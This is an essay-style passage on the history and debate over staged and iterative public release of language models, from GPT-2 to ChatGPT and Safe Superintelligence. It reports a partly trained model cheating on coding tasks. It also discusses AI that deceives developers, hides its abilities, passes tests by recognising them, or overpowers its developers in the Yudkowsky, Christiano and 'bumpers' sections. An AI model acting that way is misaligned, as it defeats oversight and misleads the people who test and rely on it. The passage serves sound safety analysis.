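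Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe what GPT-2 wrote. They began with fake news stories that a person had selected from the model's output. In one group of readers, 72% judged the stories credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. They then removed the human editor, since anyone producing propaganda in bulk would probably do the same. They gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a news article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and collected 300 continuations from each. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United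 States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none showed any sign of suspecting that the author was not human.

The rise from 6.72 to 6.91 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning was reasonable but not very strong. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare, since a propagandist can throw away the bad stories and post the good ones. Nineteen readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next smaller model. More generally, a developer that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last one can miss a large increase in danger over several releases.

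Another question was whether anyone could detect the model's writing. A simple program that OpenAI published in May could tell GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model, but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would score 50%. By November a better program was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text, still short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated in August a detector would probably need in real use.

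To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector has the same error rate on human and machine posts. At 95% accuracy, it correctly flags 9,500 machine posts but also wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is from a machine. At 99.9%, it correctly flags 9,990 and wrongly flags 990, so about ten in eleven flagged posts are from a machine.

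The study most relevant to deliberate harm came from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist. Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources and usually argued for roughly the same cause. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged.

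People could misuse GPT-2, so OpenAI watched public forums to see whether anyone did. It found some talk of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May, but nobody who seemed to be writing the necessary code. Most of the people talking about misuse understood little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to press coverage of the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably attracted some of the people it was worried about. They admit that watching forums would miss a skilled criminal group or a state, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

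By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, but two people at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November, other developers had released larger models than the one OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI still went ahead with the last stage of its own release, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

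By 2023 people were arguing about what GPT-2's staged release proved. The clean record fits equally well with the view that the delay gave people time to prepare and the view that GPT-2 was never dangerous, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the delay. The early stages were also weak tests of the later ones, because a spammer with little use for the smallest model might have found the largest one useful. The case does show that a developer can pause between sizes and use the time to replace guesses with measurements, without stopping research elsewhere. It also shows that a developer cannot keep a technique to itself for long after describing it and demonstrating that it works.

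The method also assumes that the developer controls when each stage ends. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, which ended the staged release early.

### What GPT-3's customers did with it

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020, developers could send it requests through an interface but could not download it. OpenAI started with a small private trial, put other developers on a waiting list, reviewed what they planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate. By March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list and had nearly two years of real use to report on.

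OpenAI had predicted the misuse of its models poorly. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, the main fear in the GPT-2 debate, and for malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code. It had since stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses at all and had expected others to be rare.

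One of OpenAI's precautions had addressed the wrong risk. It limited the length of text GPT-3 could produce because people in earlier disinformation campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. It later let a few customers generate longer texts as a trial and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts were the bigger risk, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists. OpenAI had not foreseen this in 2020 despite studying the subject for years, though an outsider could perhaps have guessed it.

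Laboratory tests had not helped much either. The standard academic ones often used multiple-choice questions or measured something as narrow as gender bias about occupations, whereas customers typed whatever they liked and got free text back. OpenAI built new measures around the problems it was seeing. It also regretted filtering toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it would have for a product. It had done so because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

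OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow its users' intentions more closely. The work began as research on long-term alignment, not as a commercial project, but customers overwhelmingly preferred the result. At least in this case, a safety measure made the product better, whereas Vinge had argued that safety rules weaken a machine and that competition will therefore favour the dangerous ones. OpenAI warned that safety measures would not always help commercially, since stronger systems would often take longer to evaluate, and a company that waits for the results gives up some immediate profit.

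Of all the cases before ChatGPT, this is probably the best evidence for iterative deployment. A company with expert staff that took misuse seriously had ranked the dangers wrongly, and it corrected the ranking only because outsiders used its model. But the evidence comes from the company that was selling the access, and it doesn't include counts for each kind of misuse. It also covers only the misuse that OpenAI noticed. A competent disinformation campaign is designed to look like ordinary writing, so it is harder to detect than medical spam sent out in thousands of copies. OpenAI saw little disinformation but could not be sure whether it was rare or well hidden, and in the same report it asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

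OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could look for abuse and cut off the people responsible. Once GPT-2 was public, the company could only monitor forums where people might discuss misusing it. The lesson therefore supports giving people early access through a monitored interface with limits, but it gives little support for releasing the weights.

### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a language model called Galactica, with a website where anyone could try it. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific articles and other texts, and said that it could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". On request, it wrote papers and encyclopedia articles, complete with formulas and references.

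Scientists who tried Meta's academic paper generator objected almost at once. Silicon Republic reported complaints that its output was biased and was in effect pseudo-science that looked real. Meta removed the public demo after three days. The team thanked people for their feedback and said the models would remain available to researchers (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

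LeCun's complaint described the effect of the withdrawal fairly accurately. Anyone could still get the model's code, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, so a determined fraudster lost very little. The withdrawal cut off curious people who used the model through a web browser, including those who had been finding its faults.

Public use revealed much less about Galactica than about Tay, though the two are sometimes grouped together. Researchers already knew that language models state falsehoods as facts, and Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* quotes a contemporary report that there was a large body of research on these flaws. A few scientists with an hour each could have told Meta that the references were unreliable. The company did learn how angry people would be when a system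 with this known fault came with the promise of scientific papers, which was a useful lesson about how to present a product. Three days of use also produced no clear evidence for or against harm, because critics were mostly describing what might happen if such text spread.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Before Meta released the model it came to regret, Anthropic had decided not to release one it thought it could sell. Anthropic was then a company of about 50 people, founded by former OpenAI staff. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that it had the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead.

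Anthropic mainly feared how its competitors would react. In an interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that releasing Claude might have started "an arms race" and left too little time to build such systems safely. This explanation does not depend on Claude being dangerous, because a harmless chatbot could have set off the same race if it was impressive enough.

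The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. By Amodei's estimate, "probably the world gained a few months", and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and quotes Amodei's earlier, more doubtful view: "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but "it's not totally clear-cut".

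The gain might have been larger if Anthropic's model had stayed a secret. According to a Reuters investigation based on people familiar with the events, which Inside Retail carried in June 2026, OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If this account is right, holding the model back postponed the race by at most six to eight months, counting from spring 2022, or by about three, counting from late summer, while the rumour that it existed brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months.

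This arithmetic is uncertain. We don't know that a release in the summer of 2022 would have caused the same excitement, or that OpenAI would have kept to its March date without the rumours. Amodei also has an interest in the delay having done some good. Still, a company can prevent a race by holding a model back only as long as every other capable company also waits.

Anthropic explained in 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A developer that withholds a model to avoid a race has little reason to continue once the race is on, even if the model is no safer. If the developer is withholding the model because it is unsafe, it should continue until someone fixes the problem.

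The delay gave Anthropic months to do research on a strong model, which may have been valuable. It did very little for everyone else, since schools and governments could not prepare for a system they had never heard of. According to Perrigo, ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that had worried Amodei for years.

### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT looked unpromising to the people who made it. They regarded chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release. techyes (2024) describes their debates. Some wanted a narrower tool that would help with meetings, writing or programming, because the model's limitations were obvious. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping the chatbot general, and his view prevailed.

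OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the staff saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and as a way to fix some of its flaws with feedback from the public. This more or less followed the theory of iterative deployment, since the technical step was modest and users were left to find the faults. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* mentions that Altman also hoped to beat a competitor to market, while some employees worried about rushing out an unfinished product.

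Hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw how quickly ChatGPT would grow. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Others ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

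The error matters because the case for releasing early depends on small steps. A small change in a model's abilities can have large effects once people start using it. OpenAI had only made an old model easier to use, yet competitors changed their plans, investors poured in money, and the race that Anthropic had feared began. No test of the model's abilities would have predicted this.

It is less clear that anyone could have done better. If all the staff guessed too low, a longer review by the same staff would probably have produced the same guess, and keeping ChatGPT in the laboratory until March would not have shown how many people wanted it. But even without foresight, OpenAI could have limited ChatGPT's sign-ups with a waiting list, as it had done for GPT-3's early customers. Judging by the betting pool, its staff would have expected a cap of 100,000 users in the first week to turn nobody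 away.

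## The argument for gradual public release and the replies to it, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI had been releasing models in steps since 2019, but it gave its full reasons only after ChatGPT had made the practice controversial. In February 2023, it argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. Two months later it published *Our approach to AI safety*, which is partly about what a developer can learn only from real use.

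Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, also made this case at the TED conference that April. In *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, he recalled that the default plan was to build in secret, get something extremely powerful, work out how to make it safe, then push "go" and hope. "I don't know how to execute that plan," he said, adding that it had always terrified him. In TIME's *Greg Brockman*, he calls iterative deployment the most important decision in OpenAI's history. He imagines a company that has built an AGI but never deployed anything before, and asks, "Are you gonna get that right?" Sam Altman gave a similar reason to a Stanford audience in STVP's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), warning against building AGI "in a basement" while the world is unaware.

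OpenAI never published the argument as a list of premises, but its statements fit together roughly like this:

1. AI improves in small steps, so each new system is much like the last.
2. The faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, so a developer who repairs them is practising for later.
3. Users find faults that a developer's own testers miss.
4. People and institutions adapt only to AI that they have actually met.
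5. A developer that builds in secret will eventually confront the world with one large jump.

Together these premises support iterative deployment. OpenAI also argues, separately, that wide access spreads power. The conclusion could still hold if one or two of the premises were false. If weak systems taught engineers nothing about strong ones, releasing them might still get governments' attention. But if progress came in leaps, practice on one system would prepare engineers and governments poorly for the next.

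### Small steps and sudden jumps

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. On that *discontinuous* view, developers can learn little from today's systems about making AGI safe, so the best they can do is practice by handling each system more cautiously than its abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one more step in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is *continuous* in this way, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching the current one in use.

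Brockman had some evidence for continuity. OpenAI had been able to use models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller to predict how well a model would do on coding problems. But he also described surprises. An early OpenAI model, trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, turned out to be excellent at judging whether a review was positive or negative. ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers, yet often failed when one of them had only 35 digits.

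A system's scores can rise smoothly even when an ability appears suddenly. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the system must get all of them right. If its reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95% to 99%, its chance of finishing the job rises from 12% to 36% to 82%. Engineers measuring each step would see steady improvement even as a tool that hardly ever worked became one that users could mostly rely on.

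Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls such changes "phase changes" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He is mainly concerned about points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks several OpenAI releases plausibly count as discontinuous, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He expects the most important changes to come later, when a system is capable enough both to defeat its safeguards and to make their failure disastrous. Even so, he supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, provided developers "use it in part to figure out when to stop".

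Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance institute at Oxford, raised a more practical doubt in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ greatly from anything it had deployed before.

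At a fixed rate of progress, more frequent releases would make each increase in ability smaller but leave less time to learn from each release. If ability grows at a rate of r per month and the developer releases a system every t months, each release raises ability by r × t and leaves t months to learn from it. A developer can have both small increases and a long time to learn from each one only if progress is slower. OpenAI partly accepted this in 2023, when it wrote that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, but it did not say what those junctures would be.

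OpenAI also conceded in that document that progress might not stay gradual. An AI able to speed up its own improvement could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and the company expected the final stages to be fast even if the transition began slowly. That is a large exception, since the final stages are the ones people worry about most. Even continuous progress could leave a developer only weeks to study each system.

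The 2025 post also drew criticism for its account of GPT-2. OpenAI gave its decision to withhold that model as an example of the outsized caution that goes with a discontinuous view, in which AGI arrives in a leap. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the decision and later led policy research at the company, disputed this. He wrote, as Nolan reported, that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared its lessons at each step. According to Brundage, "none of it" had depended on the discontinuous view.

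Brundage seems to be right about the history. OpenAI's stated fears in 2019 were fake news, impersonation and spam, and worrying about spam doesn't require a theory of how AGI will arrive. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the delay let OpenAI test the guess that GPT-2 was harmless while it could still turn the model off. The test wasn't a mistake just because the guess turned out to be correct.

How OpenAI remembers GPT-2 could affect its future releases. Brundage argued that if the company sees the episode as an embarrassment, anyone who objects to a release will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without it the company will keep releasing models. But OpenAI's post also states that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. The post contains both attitudes and gives no rule for choosing between them when a launch date is near.

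### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written the best-known objection before OpenAI published any of this. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in June 2022, he argues that developers must align an AI correctly on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run it at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a bad enough mistake at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He accepts that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, but doubts that enough of it will still hold when it is needed.

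One of his reasons is that a developer can't let a model do something lethal and then correct it. The model has to be trained at a safe level of capability, and its good behaviour has to carry over to a dangerous level. A more intelligent system will have options that the weaker one never had, and training on the old options may not determine how it handles the new ones.

Yudkowsky also expects many problems to stay hidden until late. A system too weak to deceive its developers will show them no deception. He suggests that if we know nothing else about when deception arises, we might guess that it comes about midway in the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear. Around half of those problems would then first arise in systems that can already deceive their developers. Some may appear only at the very end. For example, a system cannot face a real choice about whether to overpower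 its developers until it could succeed.

Developers could try to provoke the late faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous faults, reproduced each one realistically, and found solutions that still worked on the real faults.

Brockman and Yudkowsky have nearly the same fear, that a developer will switch on an enormously powerful system for the first time and have to get it right. Brockman concludes that the developer should have had plenty of practice by then. Yudkowsky would reply that the practice was with a different kind of system, so the developer would still be handling a dangerous one for the first time. OpenAI worded its position fairly carefully in 2023, saying it hoped to "minimize" situations with only one shot to get it right, without promising to eliminate them.

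Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that experiments and failures beforehand can teach us nothing about alignment. Christiano argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception before it is dangerous. He also does not expect one leap from safe training to dangerous use, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

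Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Training constantly rewards impressive performance, so it selects against systems that hold back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, Yudkowsky's usual example of a decisive weapon, people will already have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive.

Practice on earlier systems may matter a great deal even if the last attempt is critical, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous system has ten possible faults, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe unless repaired. With no repairs, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8^10, or 11%. If earlier systems reveal five of the faults and developers repair them, the chance rises to 33%. If they reveal and repair nine, it is 80%. Yudkowsky is right that a single remaining fault can be fatal, but the number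 that remain also matters a great deal, as Christiano argues.

However, Christiano's reply supports experiments more strongly than it supports public release. He agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. Customers complain when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't tell whether one that gives excellent answers would behave differently if it were powerful enough, so laboratories have to look for that kind of fault deliberately.

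### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, published in 2025, proposes relying on trial and error, with most of it done before release. It assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a given attempt will work. It therefore advises developers to expect some attempts to fail and to concentrate on detecting the failures.

The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times during training. The audits combine many methods, such as examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes something, and tries again. When the warning signs have stopped, the developer starts to use and release the model, and continues to monitor it. If a warning sign appears then, the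 developer goes back to looking for the cause. If the same problem keeps returning, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment looks so hard.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work, in which partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks by earning high scores without doing what the tasks were meant to require. Evaluations revealed this, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

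The plan depends on two hypotheses: that the warning signs will stop after fairly few attempts, and that a model which no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned. The second is harder to check because repeated testing can make the tests less reliable. If developers discard each model that is caught and try again until one passes, that model may be aligned or may be misaligned in ways the tests miss.

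The number of tests and their independence therefore matter a great deal. Suppose, in the worst case, that every attempt produces a misaligned model, and that each test independently catches 80% of them. Two tests together miss 4%, and after 20 attempts there is a 56% chance that at least one bad model has passed. Six tests together miss about 1 in 16,000, and the chance after 20 attempts is roughly 0.1%. But a model that recognises when it is being tested might pass all six for the same reason, in which case the probabilities can't be multiplied. The essay recommends "largely-independent" defences, and that researchers deliberately build misaligned models to see whether any can get past the full set. If none gets past, the essay acknowledges, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

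In support of the plan, Anthropic reported having seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is less reassuring about the kind of fault Yudkowsky describes than about obvious faults, because a model that had passed every test and not yet misbehaved would not appear among the cases Anthropic had seen.

The essay does not claim to cover his case, because it is about early AGI systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. It expects both hypotheses to start failing once systems reason far better than people. Anthropic hopes that by then trustworthy human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. The plan also needs competitors and regulators to leave developers enough time to rewind. A company that finds a warning sign a week before its rival's launch will be tempted to call the evidence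 ambiguous, and the essay concedes that much of the evidence will be ambiguous.

### Users as testers and the comparison with drugs

OpenAI treats public release as a central safeguard, whereas Anthropic's plan includes it only as a secondary one. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and still wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Its failure to predict how people would misuse GPT-3 supports that claim.

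The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has made the point more generally, saying he could not think of any other engineering field in which people had made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them.

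Both examples support the argument only partly. A crash kills the people on one aeroplane, and investigators then study the wreckage so that the other aeroplanes can be made safer. Nobody would recommend learning from crashes if the first serious one could destroy the whole fleet and kill the investigators. Aircraft makers also have to satisfy a regulator before their aircraft carry passengers.

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher of science Moti Mizrahi imagines a pharmaceutical company announcing that it will deal with a drug's known dangers through "gradual iterative deployment", so that people can get a feel for the drug as it becomes more effective. Nobody would take this seriously, he writes. Drug companies must first show that a product is safe and effective in controlled trials on volunteers who know the risks, and he wants the same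 rule for AI.

The comparison is fair about consent and the burden of proof. But drug trials are themselves a form of gradual release, with larger groups at each phase, and Mizrahi notes that they continue after approval. This is useful because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing even once in a trial of 3,000 people, but will harm about 100 of the first million patients who take the drug. No affordable trial would reliably find it. Rare faults in AI systems must often escape small tests in the same way.

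AI trials are also harder to design than drug trials. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, so that person's consent covers most of the risk, but someone can use a language model to cheat another person who never consented. A trial with a few thousand volunteers also would not show what happens to schools when every pupil has a language model.

Drug regulators can refuse to approve a drug, but iterative deployment gives no outsider the power to block a release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained to Nolan of "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with. OpenAI can reply that it tests its models first, but it also profits from releasing them and decides when the testing is enough. In 2023 OpenAI itself said it was important for developers to submit to independent audits before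 releasing new systems, and it wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Requiring an auditor's approval would meet much of Mizrahi's objection without ending gradual release.

### Time to adapt

The public and policymakers, as well as engineers, are supposed to learn from each release. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives them time to understand what is happening, experience the good and bad sides of AI for themselves, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are fairly low. Planning without this experience is difficult because, in OpenAI's view, most expert predictions in the field have been wrong.

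Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a developer who believed the argument for gradual release would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. He concluded that OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it was not doing years of research in secret and then releasing everything at once, and that there were many better plans than either of those.

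Alexander's standard is too strict to follow literally, because societies never finish adapting to anything important. But his argument needs only a weaker version, since the benefits that OpenAI lists all take time. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and a school needs at least a term to change its examinations. This adaptation begins when a system is released, and part of it has to start again if a much stronger system follows three months later. The adaptation premise therefore supports releasing systems early and then pausing, but OpenAI used it to defend releasing them early and often.

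Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. Even if the promise is sincere, someone has to decide when the threat is real. OpenAI had written that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment might shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans. Its charter also committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, typically if the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Alexander welcomed this commitment but asked who would estimate the chance and who would judge whether the rival was safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to specify the triggers in advance so that it could not change them later.

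### Release and the race between developers

At TED, the host, Chris Anderson, told Brockman that ChatGPT had sent Google, Meta and others scrambling to catch up, and that some of them were complaining that they had to release products without proper safeguards or die. Brockman replied that OpenAI thought about such questions all the time and would not always get them right. He then defended gradual release, which didn't fully answer the complaint.

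Mowshowitz thinks the complaint is the important one. He calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" and says it set off a huge increase in AI use and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. These effects don't depend on whether AI improves in small steps. A release can also help competitors copy a model and lead a whole industry to ship models as soon as they are ready. OpenAI's own list of possible harms from deployment includes "accelerating an unsafe race".

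Alexander argued that a race would leave researchers less time to learn to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected it around 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. If the new forecast was right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty, and would have to get two and a half times as much done each year to make the same progress. Better models to study and many new colleagues might make that possible, but it would be hard. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was surely not responsible for the whole change.

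He also reconstructed the best case he could for going fast, since OpenAI had not spelled one out. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can use that lead at any time by slowing down while the others catch up. If they slow down early, researchers get two extra years to study how to stop chatbots from using bad language. Researchers should learn far more from two extra years with systems that are nearly dangerous, so the careful developers should run at full speed now and slow down just before dangerous systems appear.

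This argument is clever, but its weak point is the assumption that a developer can save up a lead for later. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's successes several companies had comparable language models and small start-ups had comparable image generators. The plan also requires the same company to race for years and then stop when its commercial advantage is greatest. Alexander adds that the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One of them said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

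Withholding a model doesn't reliably prevent a race either, as Anthropic found when it held back the first Claude. The effect of one release on the race probably depends on how much it changes what competitors and investors believe, and ChatGPT changed their beliefs a great deal. A monitored interface for a few thousand programmers, like the one OpenAI had offered for GPT-3, gives a developer much of the same information about misuse with far less publicity.

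### What builds up while developers wait

Anderson also asked Brockman whether he would open a box that very probably contained wonderful gifts for everyone but had a 1% chance, disclosed in the small print, of being Pandora's box. "Absolutely not," said Brockman. He remembered asking himself, soon after OpenAI began, whether he would rather have such a box arrive in five years or in 500. He immediately felt that 500 was right, because people would have longer to prepare.

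Brockman then explained why he thought this was not a real choice. Computers get faster and algorithms improve whether or not anyone uses them to build the most powerful AI possible. If everyone holds back, the unused potential builds up, which Brockman called an "overhang". Whoever then puts the pieces together gets a very powerful system all at once, and nobody has had time to adjust. On this view, waiting makes the arrival of powerful AI more dangerous without preventing it.

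Suppose that the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year, but all developers agree to let their training runs grow only twofold. After three years, the available power has grown 64-fold and the training runs 8-fold, so a company that broke the agreement could suddenly train with eight times as much computing power as its competitors. Without the agreement, everyone's training runs would already have grown 64-fold. The agreement therefore slows the arrival of powerful systems but makes a sudden jump possible. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time and how well they enforce the agreement. OpenAI had suggested two months earlier that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to this kind of limit.

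The example also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever developers do, which is probably wrong. Companies build chips and data centres because they expect to sell AI, and the spending that Mowshowitz blames on ChatGPT pays for many of them. A long pause would make these investments less attractive and so reduce the overhang. Some overhang would remain, because ordinary computing would still improve and researchers would still have ideas.

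Alexander describes a version of the argument that concerns ideas more than computers. If researchers find the easy improvements now, later progress will depend mainly on buying more computers, which is hard to hide and slow, since a company that has just spent $100 million on computers can't quickly spend $1 billion. If the easy improvements are still undiscovered when the first slightly superhuman AI appears, it might find them itself and become vastly superhuman before anybody notices. Alexander was sceptical of this version too, because the lost time would be worth it only if everyone involved behaved well later.

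Yudkowsky rejects much of OpenAI's case but agrees with part of this argument. In *AGI Ruin* he expects five more groups to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first, because the hardware is everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He argues that if all the powerful developers refrained from building AGI, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

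Even if the overhang is real, it is a reason to keep building stronger systems, and not obviously a reason to release them. A company that trained a better model every six months and released none of them would leave no computing power unused. The public would still face a jump when the company finally released a model, but because of the secrecy rather than the overhang. Brockman's talk does not separate building from releasing, perhaps because OpenAI funded the development of its models by releasing them.

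### Safe Superintelligence

One company, Safe Superintelligence, set out to build in private. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in 2024 and started it, planning to go directly to superintelligence without selling anything first. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the company had by then raised $3 billion, and outsiders knew little else about it.

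On 25 November 2025, Sutskever explained to Patel the attraction of staying out of the market. A company with no products avoids a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and it can work on research and come out only when it is ready. It also saves money, because its competitors use much of their computing power to serve customers and need engineers and salespeople to support their products. Sutskever therefore argued that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was closer to its competitors in resources for research than the headline figures suggest. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

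But when Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was great value in having the best AI out in the world where people could see it. He also said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect his company's plans.

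His reason is a version of the premise about adaptation. He argued that people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine a much more powerful AI. He compared this to young people discussing old age, who can have the conversation but then return to a life in which they are not old. He said an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety and grow much more paranoid about their own systems, and that governments and the public would want to act.

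Sutskever's testimony is significant because he had a company and $3 billion committed to the opposite approach. But it was about how people react to AI. He did not tell Patel that weak systems reveal the faults of strong ones, or that users find what testers miss. Seeing a powerful AI can also frighten a government into acting or excite an investor into funding a competitor, and ChatGPT had both effects.

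Sutskever also thought the contrast between the two strategies was overdrawn. He told Patel that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the question was what to release first. He imagined the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. If he is right, no developer could complete the safety tests in private, because the system would not have those professional skills until it had been at work for some time.

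## Models of when to release and when to wait

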